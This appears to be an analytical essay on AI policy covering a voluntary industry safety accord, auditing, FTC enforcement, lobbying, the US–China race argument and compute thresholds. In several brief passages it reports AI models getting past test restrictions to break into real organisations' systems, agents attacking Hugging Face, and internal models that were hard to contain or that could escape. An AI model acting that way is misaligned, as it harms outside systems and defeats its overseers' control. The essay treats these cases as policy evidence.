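The auditor checks whether a company's controls work as the company intended. A company whose standard was to review one in every hundred of its agents' actions could pass the audit by doing so, even if that missed most dangerous behaviour. The deadline for standards doesn't solve this, because the standards are internal. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as calling them "minimum internal standards".

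Even so, such an audit could catch serious mistakes. During safety tests in 2026, Anthropic told its Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But a configuration error had left the test machines connected to the internet, and three models used the connection to get into the real systems of three organisations. According to *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026), the first incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found them only in late July, when a competitor's disclosure led it to search its own records. An auditor who tested the machines' internet access might have found the error sooner.

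The companies presented the Accord as a first step. Zuckerberg called it "a start" that the whole industry could agree on. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more cautious and said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the Accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. They also noted that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

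### What happens if a company breaks its promise?

The Accord sets no penalty for a company that ignores it, so the most certain consequence of having no auditor on 1 January 2027 is embarrassment. *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and that safety advocates said this was not the same as enforceable.

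US consumer protection law might still apply. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive the public, and Brinsa argues that its investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others could turn voluntary safety statements into evidence. A company that announced an audit it never carried out would be at greater legal risk than one that had promised nothing. But the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force that oversees the Accord, and he might be reluctant to act against a company over an agreement that his task force presents as a success.

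Courts can also make companies pay for harm, whatever the companies have promised. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But a lawsuit like this usually comes after the damage, which the Accord's controls are supposed to prevent. The administration could also punish a company, as it did in June when it used export controls against Anthropic, but the Accord doesn't commit it to do so.

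Duball describes the Accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and Congress has been deadlocked on. Voluntary promises can make a law seem less urgent, but they could also make one easier to pass, because companies that have already hired auditors can't easily claim that an audit requirement is impossible. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, so lawmakers may soon test this.

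### Drafting bills and funding candidates

Developers also try to influence binding laws before they pass. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill under consideration. Anthropic's bill would not have required outside evaluators to have a licence, and it would have let the government block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that the company would rewrite it.

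The court requirement fits Anthropic's earlier call for a fair legal process to block unsafe releases, and a hearing would protect developers from arbitrary orders. But "imminent" is a hard standard to meet for a model whose dangerous abilities may appear only after people start using it, and a regulator would have to get its evidence from the company it wanted to stop. Anthropic was therefore asking for a binding law while trying to limit how the government could use it.

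AI companies, executives and investors also funded groups on both sides of the AI regulation debate in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state AI laws, started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. Meta set up separate groups to support candidates in state elections. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger safeguards.

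After the elections, the news site Transformer judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well, though it thought AI had decided few races outside some local contests. The results are therefore weak evidence of what the money achieved. A group can spend heavily on a candidate who was going to lose anyway, and donations may affect how politicians vote on a bill even when they don't change who wins.

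### Would regulation help China win?

AI companies often argue that rules would let China overtake the United States. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google wrote that the outcome of a global competition would depend on policy decisions. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws made the same argument that year. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025, but it never became law.

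Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". It treats every month of extra speed as worth more to national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring. He argues that it depends on three assumptions:

- A country that moves faster gains a lead that lasts.
- Safety rules slow developers down significantly.
- The lead makes the country safer, even after counting the dangers of weaker oversight.

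He disputes the first assumption with figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. A government that permanently gives up its safety rules may therefore gain an advantage that lasts only months. But the same figures also support the companies' case, because a small lead is easy to lose. How long a rule delays each model matters more than whether a country regulates at all. If American developers are six months ahead, a safety test that takes one month leaves them five months ahead, while a year-long approval process would put them behind.

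Abiri's evidence on the second assumption is less direct. He argues that clear rules can encourage investment and that well-designed ones may speed up innovation, but acknowledges that much of the research concerns environmental regulation. A carmaker can recover the cost of cleaner engines over many years, whereas an AI developer may replace its best model within months and could lose a large share of that model's sales to even a short delay.

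On the third, he expects cyberattacks and large-scale misinformation first, then wider access to biological weapons, and eventually systems that people can't control. Fewer safeguards at home could expose a country to all of these dangers even if it stayed ahead of its rivals. This is his strongest argument, because a rival's weaker model doesn't stop criminals from misusing the leading one. But it doesn't justify every safety rule, and a country with the best models may also defend itself better against attacks.

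The argument from rivalry can also reinforce itself. If the United States drops a rule because it fears China, China has more reason to drop one too, and neither gains much of an advantage. Abiri calls the result "mutually assured deregulation". In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents, so they haven't entirely ruled out cooperation. Days later, though, Trump said he hadn't wanted to do anything with China because the United States was ahead.

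### Why would a developer ask for binding rules?

A developer can sincerely want a law that slows everyone down and still refuse to slow down alone. For example, two developers might each have to decide whether to spend more time testing their models. The profits below are invented and allow for the average cost of a serious accident, which would bring lawsuits and restrictions for both developers.

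| Choices | Developer A's profit | Developer B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both test for longer | $9 billion | $9 billion |
| Only A tests for longer | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| Only B tests for longer | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| Neither tests for longer | $7 billion | $7 billion |

A and B each earn more by releasing quickly, whatever the other does. So both release quickly and earn $7 billion each, although they would earn $9 billion each if a law made both test for longer.

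The two companies could also agree to slow down, but competition law restricts such agreements because rivals could use them to keep better or cheaper products off the market. In September 2026, AI companies were asking Washington for more safety regulation and for exemptions from competition law that would let them agree on limits to development. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that FTC Chair Ferguson doubted their sincerity. The two requests are consistent, since either would solve the problem in the table, but his doubt is reasonable if the companies would set and check the limits themselves.

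Large developers may also gain from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. A $50 million compliance bill is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year, but 25% for one that takes in $200 million. This difference gives a regulator reason to exempt small companies whose models pose little risk, but it doesn't prove that a large company's request for regulation is insincere.

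Developers supported California's law on frontier models to different degrees. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, before the legislature passed it. OpenAI asked the governor to treat developers that had signed the EU's code as complying with the state's rules. This would have spared developers duplicate work but left California dependent on EU officials to enforce its safety policy.

### Models the rules don't reach

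A developer can follow every rule and still have powerful models that no regulator has examined, partly because many rules apply only when a company releases a model. The EU's AI Act mainly regulates general-purpose models that companies put on the market. Its preamble excludes a model used purely for internal processes, provided those processes aren't essential to a product or service the company supplies to others and don't affect people's rights. A model that writes most of the code for a company's public products might not qualify for this exclusion, but a regulator would first have to learn how the company used it.

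In November 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these internal models had been hard to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and some were discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back.

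This doesn't prove that either company is avoiding regulation. A developer that holds back its best model gives up sales, and difficulty controlling the model is reason enough to hold it back. But the public may still face some of the risk, because an agent that escapes during an internal test can attack outside systems even if no customer has used it. Lawmakers can act before a model is released. California requires large frontier developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The White House Accord also calls for monitoring during training, although nobody can enforce it.

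A rule can also miss a strong model if the developer trained it efficiently. Schwab and colleagues explain that California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year below this threshold. Some of the models below the threshold had advanced the frontier.

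This doesn't prove evasion either, because computing power is expensive and a developer would want to use less of it even if no law existed. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in models' abilities to better algorithms, which lower the amount of computing needed for a given ability. If that amount falls by three quarters each year, a model that once took 4 × 10²⁶ operations takes 10²⁶ a year later and 2.5 × 10²⁵ the year after that. A fixed threshold would cover the first version and miss the last, although both could do the same things.

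The EU's threshold is lower, at 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can also designate a model below it based on the model's abilities. California requires a state agency to recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from 2027. Testing abilities directly would identify efficient models more reliably than counting operations, but regulators would need access to a model before knowing whether their rules applied to it.
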